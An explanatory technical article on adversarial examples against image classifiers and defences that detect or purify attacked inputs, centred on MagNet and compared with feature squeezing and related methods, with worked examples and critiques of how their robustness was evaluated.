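# Defending classifiers by detecting adversarial inputs and moving the rest away from decision boundaries

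## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a trained classifier gets it wrong while a person would not. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors demonstrated such inputs against neural networks in 2013. Most work since then has dealt with images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the predicted label from "panda" to "gibbon".

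One response is adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on attacked inputs. Other defences leave the trained classifier unchanged and work on its inputs. A detector flags inputs that look unlike normal data, and a transformation alters the rest so that the classifier is more likely to label them correctly. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combined the two parts and called the transformation a reformer; later papers mostly call it purification. The classifier without either part is called the static model.

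### Classifiers and their boundaries

An image is a list of numbers, so it is a point x in a space with one dimension per number. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 dimensions. Images in MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, have 784 dimensions. Researchers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1.

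A neural network classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class from x. The logits are written Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. The softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The largest output is the classifier's confidence. It depends only on how far the top logit exceeds each of the others, and it can be close to 1 even when the predicted label is badly wrong.

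The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. In a space of n dimensions, it is a surface of n − 1 dimensions, made of pieces that each separate the regions of two classes. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a nearby point on the other side of that surface. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) compares the real boundary with that of a perfect classifier, which would run exactly between the classes. The real boundary deviates from the perfect one, and adversarial examples lie in the volume between them. That volume must be small, because otherwise an attacker could find an adversarial example with a few samples of random noise instead of having to search for one.

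### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search as a constrained maximisation. Let y be the correct label and let L be the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives to y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

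For images there is one more condition, that every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until someone states the norm ‖·‖. Three norms are common:

- The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed.
- The L2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L∞ or maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

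The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, so each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used this budget for eight of the nine defences they re-tested in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5 that the same researchers used on CIFAR-10 images.

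Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still handles correctly after a stated attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the ideal definition, in which an input counts only if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the failures. The result is an upper bound on the true figure, so a high number may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

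Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to attempt the maximisation. For the maximum norm, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. If the result exceeds the budget, Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. (The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single such step of size ε.) The loss surface is bumpy, so PGD could stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They tested plain networks with usable gradients, and a transformation in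 front of the classifier may make the gradients unusable.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round, looking for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pick a target label t and minimise

‖δ‖² + c · max( largest other logit − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ )

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as the target's logit rises above the others. The attack finds the constant c by binary search, because too small a value leaves the label unchanged and too large a value makes the perturbation larger than necessary. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the maximum-norm version of the attack succeeded on every image with an average change of 0.013, or roughly 3/255, for randomly chosen targets.

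The parameter κ is the attack's confidence setting. With κ = 0, the target label only has to be barely ahead, so the result lies just across the boundary. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target's logit leads by κ, and the result generally lies further from the boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also notes. Because κ is measured in logits, a lead of 10 makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

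High-confidence adversarial examples require more distortion, but they transfer better. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on one model and uses it on another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and found that the share of examples that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. An attacker who cannot see a defence in full can therefore compensate with a higher κ, although the larger distortion may make the examples easier to detect.

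### The manifold assumption

Almost every point in a 3,072-dimensional image space looks like noise, and the images that cameras produce fill a tiny part of it. These defences rely on the working assumption that this part is a thin, connected sheet of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. The assumption is also that adversarial examples lie off this manifold, while normal inputs lie on or near it.

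There is good evidence that the data manifold has few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class at about 10 by counting the directions in which the images vary substantially, and at about 20 from the distances between nearest neighbours.

Meng and Chen partly build the claim about adversarial examples into their definition, under which an adversarial example is an input that does not occur naturally and that the classifier labels differently from the prevailing human judgement. They require that the input not occur naturally in order to exclude ordinary test errors, natural photographs that the classifier happens to get wrong. But that condition sets no minimum distance from the manifold. A defence needs the distance to be large enough to measure or small enough to repair. That adversarial examples meet this requirement is an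 empirical claim, which Carlini and Wagner disputed the same year in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier fails on adversarial examples, and each part of MagNet addresses one of them. The first is that an input may be far from the manifold. A digit classifier, for instance, must return one of its ten labels even for an image that contains no digit. MagNet's detector therefore estimates an input's distance to the manifold and rejects the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. The second reason is that an input may be close to the manifold but in a spot where the classifier generalises badly because it saw no training examples there. Any threshold strict enough to catch such an input would also reject many normal ones, so the reformer replaces the input with a similar one on or near the manifold, where the classifier is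 reliable. Both the detector and the reformer are autoencoders, networks trained on normal data to reproduce their input.

The reformer must return a point that is both close to the manifold and in the original class. Finding a plausible image near the attacked one does not guarantee that the image belongs to that class.

### Two ways of moving an input to safety

Some defences move inputs towards the data manifold, as MagNet does. Others move them towards higher confidence in whatever label the classifier currently predicts, which can be the opposite direction. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2021) takes the second approach. Its defence layer computes the predicted label ŷ, finds a perturbation γ that lowers the loss for ŷ, and passes x + γ to the classifier. The rationale is that attacks push inputs towards the decision boundary, so a defence should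 push them away from it.

This procedure keeps the label that the classifier already gives an input. That protects clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the system classifies correctly, but it also preserves the wrong label of a successful adversarial example, which has already crossed the boundary and is pushed deeper into the wrong region by the layer. Croce and colleagues conclude that the defence has the same decision boundary as the static model, apart from rare numerical errors when the steps are large. The defence can still make that boundary harder for some attacks to find.

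A classifier can also be confident about inputs that are not natural images. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images, and many of them look like noise to a person. Because the high-confidence region extends along nearly every dimension, moving an input into it does not bring the input closer to the manifold.

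### An example in the plane

A two-dimensional example illustrates both kinds of movement. Suppose that normal data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and that inputs belong to the positive class if x₁ is positive and to the negative class if x₁ is negative. The classifier returns the sign of the score x₁ + 3·x₂. The weight of 3 on x₂ is a mistake, but x₂ is zero on the line, so the classifier labels every normal input correctly and testing it on normal data can't expose the mistake.

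The clean input (0.6, 0) has a score of 0.6. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, here 0.6/√10, or about 0.19. (DeepFool, another well-known attack, repeatedly approximates a neural network as linear in this way and takes a step.) The shortest route to the boundary ends at (0.54, −0.18) and runs mostly off the line, in a direction in which normal data never vary. A perturbation of length 0.2 along this route gives roughly (0.537, −0.190), with a score of −0.03, which flips the label. Random noise would rarely flip it, since only about 0.7% of perturbations spread evenly over the disc of radius 0.2 cross the boundary.

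A perfect projection onto the line, placed in front of the classifier, sets x₂ to zero, so the attacked input becomes (0.537, 0) and gets the right label again. The combined system uses only the sign of x₁, so its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. To cross it, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.6, a little over three times as long as before.

The combined system still has a boundary. An attacker with a budget of 0.61 can reach (−0.01, 0), which lies on the line, so a detector that measures distance from the line gives zero there. In this example the new point belongs to the negative class, so the system's answer is correct. With images, this is not guaranteed, because neither the classifier nor the learned manifold matches human judgement everywhere.

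A learned projection is also imperfect. If it leaves a fraction k of x₂ in place, the combined score is x₁ + 3k·x₂ and the distance to the boundary is 0.6/√(1 + 9k²). The distance is 0.57 when a tenth of x₂ remains, close to the 0.6 of a perfect projection, but it falls to 0.33 when half remains, which loses most of the gain.

Moving towards higher confidence, by contrast, reinforces the label the system already predicts. From the attacked point (0.537, −0.190), where the prediction is negative, a step of length 0.5 that raises confidence leads to about (0.38, −0.66). The score falls from −0.03 to −1.61, so the system is now much more confident in the wrong label. From the clean input, a confidence-raising step of the same length leads to about (0.76, 0.47). The label stays correct and the score rises to 2.18, but the input has left the line on which all the normal data lie. The attacker's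 distance remains 0.19.

### What the attacker knows

The projection roughly tripled the shortest distance to the boundary, and that gain holds whatever the attacker knows. Real defences seldom give such a clear result, and their measured strength depends heavily on what the tester lets the attacker know. An oblivious attacker knows the classifier but not that it is defended. A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design and training data but not its trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows everything except the outcome of future random draws. Croce and colleagues, for example, withhold only the state of the random number generator.

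| Attacker | Classifier | Design of the defence | Parameters of the defence | Name in MagNet | Name in Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | known | unknown | unknown | blackbox | zero-knowledge |
| Grey-box | known | known | unknown | graybox | limited-knowledge |
| White-box | known | known | known | whitebox | perfect-knowledge |

The MagNet paper uses "blackbox" differently from most of the literature, where a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as in the glossary in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). MagNet's blackbox attacker knows the classifier's structure, parameters and training procedure, and can therefore compute exact gradients through it, but does not know the detector or the reformer. Defending the classifier is therefore harder than the name suggests, although the attacker's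 ignorance of the defence still gives the defender a very easy setting in that respect.

The grey-box definitions also differ slightly. Meng and Chen give the attacker the training set, while Carlini and Wagner give only a separate set of similar size and quality. Under either definition, the natural attack is to train a copy of the defence, attack the copy, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. Carlini and Wagner later used this approach in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

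An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces. A white-box attack, which has full access, need not be adaptive. Alfarra and colleagues list the two separately. Their white-box tests use a general-purpose set of attacks with access to gradients, while their adaptive test uses an attack built for their layer. A "white-box" figure in a paper may therefore come from an attack that nobody adjusted to the defence.

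An attack that works for an oblivious attacker is also available to a better-informed one, so a defense that withstands the best possible white-box attack withstands weaker attackers too. Most of MagNet's published figures come from tests against oblivious attackers, and stopping those attackers does not show that a defense would stop the other two kinds.

### Scoring a defence that can refuse to answer

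An ordinary classifier is right or wrong, but a system with a detector can also reject an input. Meng and Chen settle how to count this with a rule that treats the two kinds of input differently:

- On a normal input, the defence is correct only if it returns the label a person would give.
- On an adversarial example, the defence is correct if it returns that label or if it rejects the input.

Counting a rejection as a success is reasonable where a rejection does little harm and a wrong label is dangerous. But a system that rejects everything then scores 100% on adversarial examples, so the score is uninformative without the clean accuracy. Meng and Chen report both. MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. They call the CIFAR-10 reduction small, but whether it is depends on how often attacks occur. If one input in a thousand is adversarial,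 then among 10,000 CIFAR-10 inputs MagNet can prevent at most ten errors, and it mishandles about 380 harmless inputs that the static model would have got right.

The rule is also generous because it counts rejecting an attacked image as correct even when the static model still labels that image correctly. Test sets usually include some of these images because attacks do not always succeed. In MagNet's mildest MNIST test, they made up 96.8% of the set.

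A detection rate alone doesn't show how many normal inputs a detector rejects. Carlini and Wagner re-tested two detectors that had been trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, both caught at least 98% of attacks by attackers unaware of the detector. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of normal images. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were adversarial, such a detector would catch 70 of them and reject 3,960 normal images.

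## Building the detectors and the transformation from autoencoders

### What came before MagNet

Some of the detectors Carlini and Wagner re-tested were trained on adversarial examples. Other work used autoencoders to clean adversarial inputs. MagNet does both detection and cleaning, with networks trained only on normal data.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder on MNIST to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits and leave unattacked digits unchanged. Without it, their classifiers got almost every adversarial example wrong. Putting the autoencoder in front of the classifiers reduced the error to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the attack came from a network that was not used in the autoencoder's training. They also trained a denoising autoencoder only to remove Gaussian noise from normal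 digits. It required no knowledge of the attack and reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%. Gu and Rigazio describe this as almost as good, though it is two to four times the first autoencoder's error on attacks it was trained on.

They also found the idea's weakness, which is that an attacker can compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together, since the pair is just a larger neural network. When they did this with the first autoencoder, the new attacks needed only 40% to 60% of the distortion that had fooled the classifier alone. The same weakness is the main objection to MagNet, which was published three years later.

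In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a middle layer of a trained classifier and taught it to tell normal images from adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, this detector was right more than 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, against every attack strong enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 30%. But its accuracy depended on the kind of attack it was trained on. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was 89% accurate against that method but 61% accurate against the Euclidean version of DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the CIFAR-10 detector caught 99% of simple attacks, but found that it did far worse against their own.

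A detector's performance also depends on the size of the perturbations it was trained on. Detectors that Metzen and colleagues trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. According to Meng and Chen, a detector trained on small perturbations mistakes many normal images for adversarial ones. Either way, the defender has to guess what the attacker will do, and the attacker can act after the detector has been trained.

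Training on normal data means the defender doesn't have to guess how an attacker will generate adversarial examples. In their conference slides, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Chen name this as one of two properties they wanted. The other was to leave the classifier unmodified, so that anyone can add the defence to a classifier already in use.

### The reformer

MagNet runs its detectors first and rejects an input if any of them flags it. The reformer transforms every other input, including normal ones, and the classifier labels the result.

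The reformer is an autoencoder, made of an encoder e that maps an image to a hidden representation and a decoder d that maps it back, so ae(x) = d(e(x)). Training minimises the mean squared error between x and ae(x) over normal images. This loss doesn't depend on labels, attacks or the classifier, so one reformer can be used with many classifiers. Limiting the network's capacity is meant to make it learn only the patterns that normal images share, so that its output omits the adversarial perturbation.

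Meng and Chen's networks are tiny. The CIFAR-10 design has three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and three filters in each hidden layer, or roughly 250 trainable weights. The MNIST reformer has five such layers and about 310 weights, with a pooling step in the middle that halves the resolution and a later step that restores it. They trained the networks for 400 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST, and did not tune the settings beyond getting them to work.

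The CIFAR-10 autoencoder lacks the narrow middle layer that forces textbook autoencoders to compress, and its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image itself. It is a denoising autoencoder, trained to recover each clean image from a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.025, which discourages it from simply copying its input. Each output pixel depends only on the 7 × 7 pixels around it, so the network can learn what small patches of photographs look like but can't detect whether the picture contains a horse. "Learned smoothing filter" may describe the result more accurately than "manifold".

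Meng and Chen also considered a reformer that only adds random noise and clips the result to the valid range. They rejected it because the noise does not depend on the distribution of normal data, so it changes normal and adversarial inputs alike, whereas a good reformer should barely change the normal ones. The earlier experiments with simple filters had shown a similar problem. A strong blur still left Gu and Rigazio's convolutional network wrong on 43.8% of adversarial examples and raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

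Noise has since worked better in another field. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. An attack raised it from 1.25% to 69.35%, and adding plain Gaussian noise to the recordings brought it back down to 3.80%. The same noise more than doubled the error on unattacked recordings, to 2.95%, the drawback Meng and Chen had in mind. It also failed when the attacker took it into account, with an error of 41.6%.

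### Detecting by reconstruction error

MagNet's first type of detector measures how badly an autoencoder reproduces the input:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

If the autoencoder projected images perfectly onto the manifold, E(x) would be the distance from x to the manifold. A real autoencoder makes errors even on normal images, so E(x) is only a proxy for that distance.

The choice of norm affects which errors stand out. Suppose the autoencoder is off by 0.01 on each of 100 pixels in one image and by 1 on a single pixel in another. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences, is 1 for both. The L2 norm is 0.1 for the first image and 1 for the second, so it is much more sensitive to a few large differences. Meng and Chen judged that one detector of each kind was enough for both cases. They used both on MNIST, each with a different small autoencoder, and only the L1 detector on CIFAR-10.

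Reconstruction error is best at detecting large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's maximum-norm attack needed an average change of 0.013, about half the standard deviation of the noise that MagNet's autoencoder learns to remove. The attack may therefore add little to the error that the autoencoder makes anyway.

### Detecting by a change in the prediction

For inputs with a small reconstruction error, Meng and Chen run the classifier on both x and ae(x) and compare the two sets of class probabilities. The autoencoder hardly changes a normal image, so the probabilities should hardly change either. An adversarial example's label depends on a fragile perturbation, so even a slight alteration can shift its probabilities a lot.

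They measure the shift between the two distributions P and Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no class in common.

There is a numerical problem, because the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class whenever the top logit has a large lead. Suppose that the logits are (30, 10, 0) before the autoencoder and (22, 14, 0) after it. The lead of the top class has shrunk from 20 to 8, which is a big change, yet the probability of that class only falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.9997. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, which flattens the probabilities:

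| Temperature | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.641, 0.288, 0.071 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 0.481, 0.292, 0.227 | 0.417, 0.342, 0.241 | 0.002 |

At T = 10, the divergence is more than 200 times as large as at T = 1. At T = 40 it falls again because both distributions are close to uniform. The best temperature depends on the size of the logits. If the logits in the example were four times as large, the divergence would be 0.028 at T = 40 and 0.013 at T = 10. MagNet uses two divergence detectors on CIFAR-10, one at T = 10 and one at T = 40. In Meng and Chen's tests, T = 10 worked better on low-confidence attacks and T = 40 worked better on high-confidence attacks, which is consistent with the example.

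No temperature helps if the input is so far inside the wrong class that passing it through the autoencoder leaves its logits almost unchanged. The predictions before and after the autoencoder then match, though both are wrong, and only the reconstruction error can still show that the input is adversarial.

### Setting the thresholds

To set each detector's threshold, Meng and Chen choose an acceptable false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector may flag. They run the detector on 5,000 normal images held back from training and take the lowest threshold that keeps within that rate. (The paper has "highest", evidently a mistake, since a high enough threshold flags nothing.) They use no adversarial examples in this calculation. The chosen rate is 0.1% for each MNIST detector. For CIFAR-10, it is 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each of the two divergence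 detectors.

An image is rejected if any detector flags it, so the combined false alarm rate can exceed that of each detector. On CIFAR-10 the combined rate is 2.5% if the three detectors never flag the same normal image, and 1% if their false alarms overlap as much as possible. If the detectors err independently, it is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 2.48%. On MNIST the combined rate is between 0.1% and 0.2%.

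Most systems receive few attacks, so even these low false positive rates would make most flags false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, and a detector with a false positive rate of 2.5% raises about 25,000 false alarms. Even if it catches every attack, only one flag in 250 is real. At the MNIST rate of 0.2%, one in 21 is real. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to be one in 10,000. A validation set of 5,000 images is too small to set that threshold, because the rate would allow only half a false positive. Even the 0.1% threshold depends on the five most unusual validation images, so the false positive rate on new images could easily be half or double the target.

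Calibration also assumes that future normal inputs will resemble the validation set. A new camera or a dirty lens can raise the scores even without an attack.

### Results against oblivious attackers

Meng and Chen ran ten attacks on each dataset. All were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. In the table, "alone" is the static model's accuracy on the attacked images, and "MagNet" is the share of those images that MagNet either rejected or labelled correctly. The iterative method, an early form of PGD, repeats small fast gradient sign steps.

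| Attack | Norm | MNIST budget | Alone | MagNet | CIFAR-10 budget | Alone | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative | L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative | L∞ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
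| Iterative | L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative | L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | L∞ | – | 19.1% | 99.4% | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | – | 0.0% | 99.5% | – | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | – | 0.0% | 99.8% | – | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | – | 0.0% | 92.0% | – | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The first six MNIST rows are weak evidence because the static model already classifies at least 72% of those images correctly. Their maximum-norm budgets are 0.005 and 0.01, whereas much of the literature allows 0.3 on MNIST. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner rows are more informative, and MagNet does very well on them.

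On CIFAR-10, MagNet handled larger perturbations better. When the iterative attack's Euclidean limit doubled from 0.25 to 0.50, the static model's accuracy fell from 18.4% to 6.6%, but MagNet's score rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. The larger perturbations did more damage to the classifier but were easier for the detectors to catch, so an attacker who knew about MagNet would not have used them.

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, varying the attack's confidence setting κ from 0 to 100. At low κ, adversarial examples lie close to normal data and just across the decision boundary, so the reformer usually moves them back. As κ rises, the reformer fails more often, but the distortion grows and the detectors catch more of the examples. At intermediate κ, some examples are too far across the boundary for the reformer to correct but not distorted enough to detect,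 so the combined score dips, though it stays above 80%. On MNIST, they tested κ from 0 to 40 and found no dip, with scores above 99% throughout. They think a dip should exist there too but is hidden by the strength of both the classifier and MagNet.

MagNet lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 0.3 points on MNIST, or three of the 1,000 test images, and by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, reformers of a slightly different design, tested without detectors, had an average clean accuracy of 89.0%, against 90.6% for the static model. This suggests that reforming accounts for about 1.6 of the 3.8 points and false alarms for the other 2.2, which is close to what a combined false positive rate of 2.5% would produce.

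Meng and Chen acknowledge that their results may look good only because the attacks of the time were too weak. Their demo code covers one of their tests, the Euclidean Carlini-Wagner attack by an attacker unaware of the defence, and does not implement any attacks. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own attack code and defeated MagNet the same year.

### Choosing an autoencoder at random

Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to withstand a white-box attack. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer and classifier together, every resulting example fooled the pair. They argue that any defence short of a perfect classifier will fail against a white-box attacker, and they aimed for the easier goal of stopping a grey-box attacker.

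The defense borrows an idea from cryptography, where everyone may know the cipher as long as the key is secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or even each input. An attack then has to work on all of them, provided that the attacker can't predict the choice and that an attack on one autoencoder rarely works on another. A good cipher already meets the second condition, because breaking one key doesn't help with the next.

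To make n autoencoders differ, Meng and Chen train them together with the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and m(x) is the average of the n outputs. The first sum asks each autoencoder to reproduce the image. The second rewards it for deviating from the average. They used eight autoencoders, trained them separately for three passes through the data and then together for ten more with α = 0.2.

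The reward is weaker than it looks. By a standard identity, the first sum equals n · MSE(x, m(x)) + Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x)), so it already contains a penalty on deviating from the average. The whole loss is therefore

L(x) = n · MSE(x, m(x)) + (1 − α) Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x))

With α = 0.2, disagreement among the autoencoders still raises the loss, but at 80% of the rate it would with α = 0. Disagreement would lower the loss only if α were above 1, and then the loss would have no minimum. Much of the difference between the eight autoencoders probably comes from their random starting weights. Meng and Chen do not report a run with α = 0, which would confirm or refute this.

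They tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on a single network, so they removed the detectors and attacked the classifier together with one autoencoder at a time. High-confidence examples would have been an unfair test without detectors, so they set the attack's confidence parameter, κ, to 0. When the defender used the autoencoder under attack, accuracy was 0% or 0.1%. With any of the other seven, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When the defender chose an autoencoder at random, it was between 80.3% and 81.7%, depending on which one was attacked.

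The last figure follows from the other two. The defender picks the autoencoder that the attacker targeted one time in eight, and fails. The accuracy is about 93% the other seven times, so the average is ⅞ × 93%, or about 81%. With 100 autoencoders, the same calculation would give 92%. This calculation assumes that the attacker targets only one autoencoder, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy against an attacker who looks for a perturbation that works on several at once. The low κ also helps the defence, because examples that barely cross the boundary transfer badly. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the random choice by attacking autoencoders that they had trained themselves.

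### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reached the before-and-after comparison independently of MagNet and without training anything. Their transformations, called squeezers, are standard image operations that discard detail:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of 2ⁱ levels. With i = 1 every pixel becomes black or white.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel by the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels.
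- Non-local smoothing replaces a patch by an average of similar patches from a wider area of the image.

Different squeezers remove different perturbations. On MNIST, reducing the images to black and white raised accuracy under the maximum-norm Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 100%, because a change of 0.3 does not move a nearly white pixel past the cutoff of 0.5. This reduction did not help against the L0 version, which changes a few pixels drastically, but with median smoothing the classifier correctly labeled up to two thirds of the images from that attack.

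The detector computes the L1 distance between the classifier's probabilities before and after each squeezer and uses the largest as its score, which ranges from 0 to 2. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the normal images used for calibration exceed it. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so squeezing hardly changes the classifier's probabilities for a normal digit. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.14, which means that for about one normal photograph in twenty, squeezing shifts more than 57% of the probability to other classes.

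Such a disruptive transformation would make a poor reformer. Median smoothing alone cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 89.3%. But feature squeezing uses the squeezed image only for the comparison and takes the label from the original, so squeezing affects the result for a normal input only if the detector flags it. MagNet classifies the reformed version of every input it accepts, so its reformer can cause errors even on normal inputs that pass the detector.

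Xu and colleagues tested the detector against eleven attacks, using 100 images per attack and assuming the attacker was unaware of the defence. It caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. The false positive rates on fresh normal images were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%, so on ImageNet the 5% limit did not hold outside the calibration data. A companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

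On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from the Euclidean Carlini-Wagner attack but only 20.8% of those from the fast gradient sign method, the oldest and crudest attack in the set. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector misses the cruder attack because mild squeezing cannot undo its larger perturbations. MagNet handled the same method easily, although with larger perturbation budgets. Changes in prediction seem better suited to detecting small, precise perturbations, while reconstruction error seems better suited to detecting large, imprecise ones.

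The same researchers ran MagNet's detectors on their own adversarial examples and adjusted their thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates:

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet's detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 50.5% |

The percentages are shares of successful adversarial examples detected. Feature squeezing's main reported figures drop by about 20 points at these stricter settings. MagNet's detectors found only half of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen reported much higher scores on that dataset, but they also counted every example that the reformer repaired and used a different set of attacks.

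Wiyatno and colleagues note that the evidence for feature squeezing comes from tests against attackers who did not know about it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger attack settings were enough to get past the combined detector.

### Training the transformation for the comparison

MagNet's autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels, although the divergence detector cares about predictions. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, regard this as the wrong target. An attack makes a minimal change to the pixels and a maximal change to the output, so an autoencoder that reproduces its input faithfully may reproduce the perturbation too. They keep the classifier M frozen and train the autoencoder to minimise

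KL( M(x) ‖ M(ae(x)) )

over normal images. The output may look like anything at all, as long as the classifier gives it the same probabilities as the original. In practice it looks like noise to a person. The same divergence then serves as the detection score, with a threshold set on normal data as in MagNet, and for a flagged input the system returns the classifier's label for ae(x).

They tested this with oblivious attackers, although they call the setting grey-box. Changing the loss made little difference on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer classifier scored 93.2% before the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under the attack, accuracy was 16.5% with the pixel loss and 80.5% with the prediction loss.

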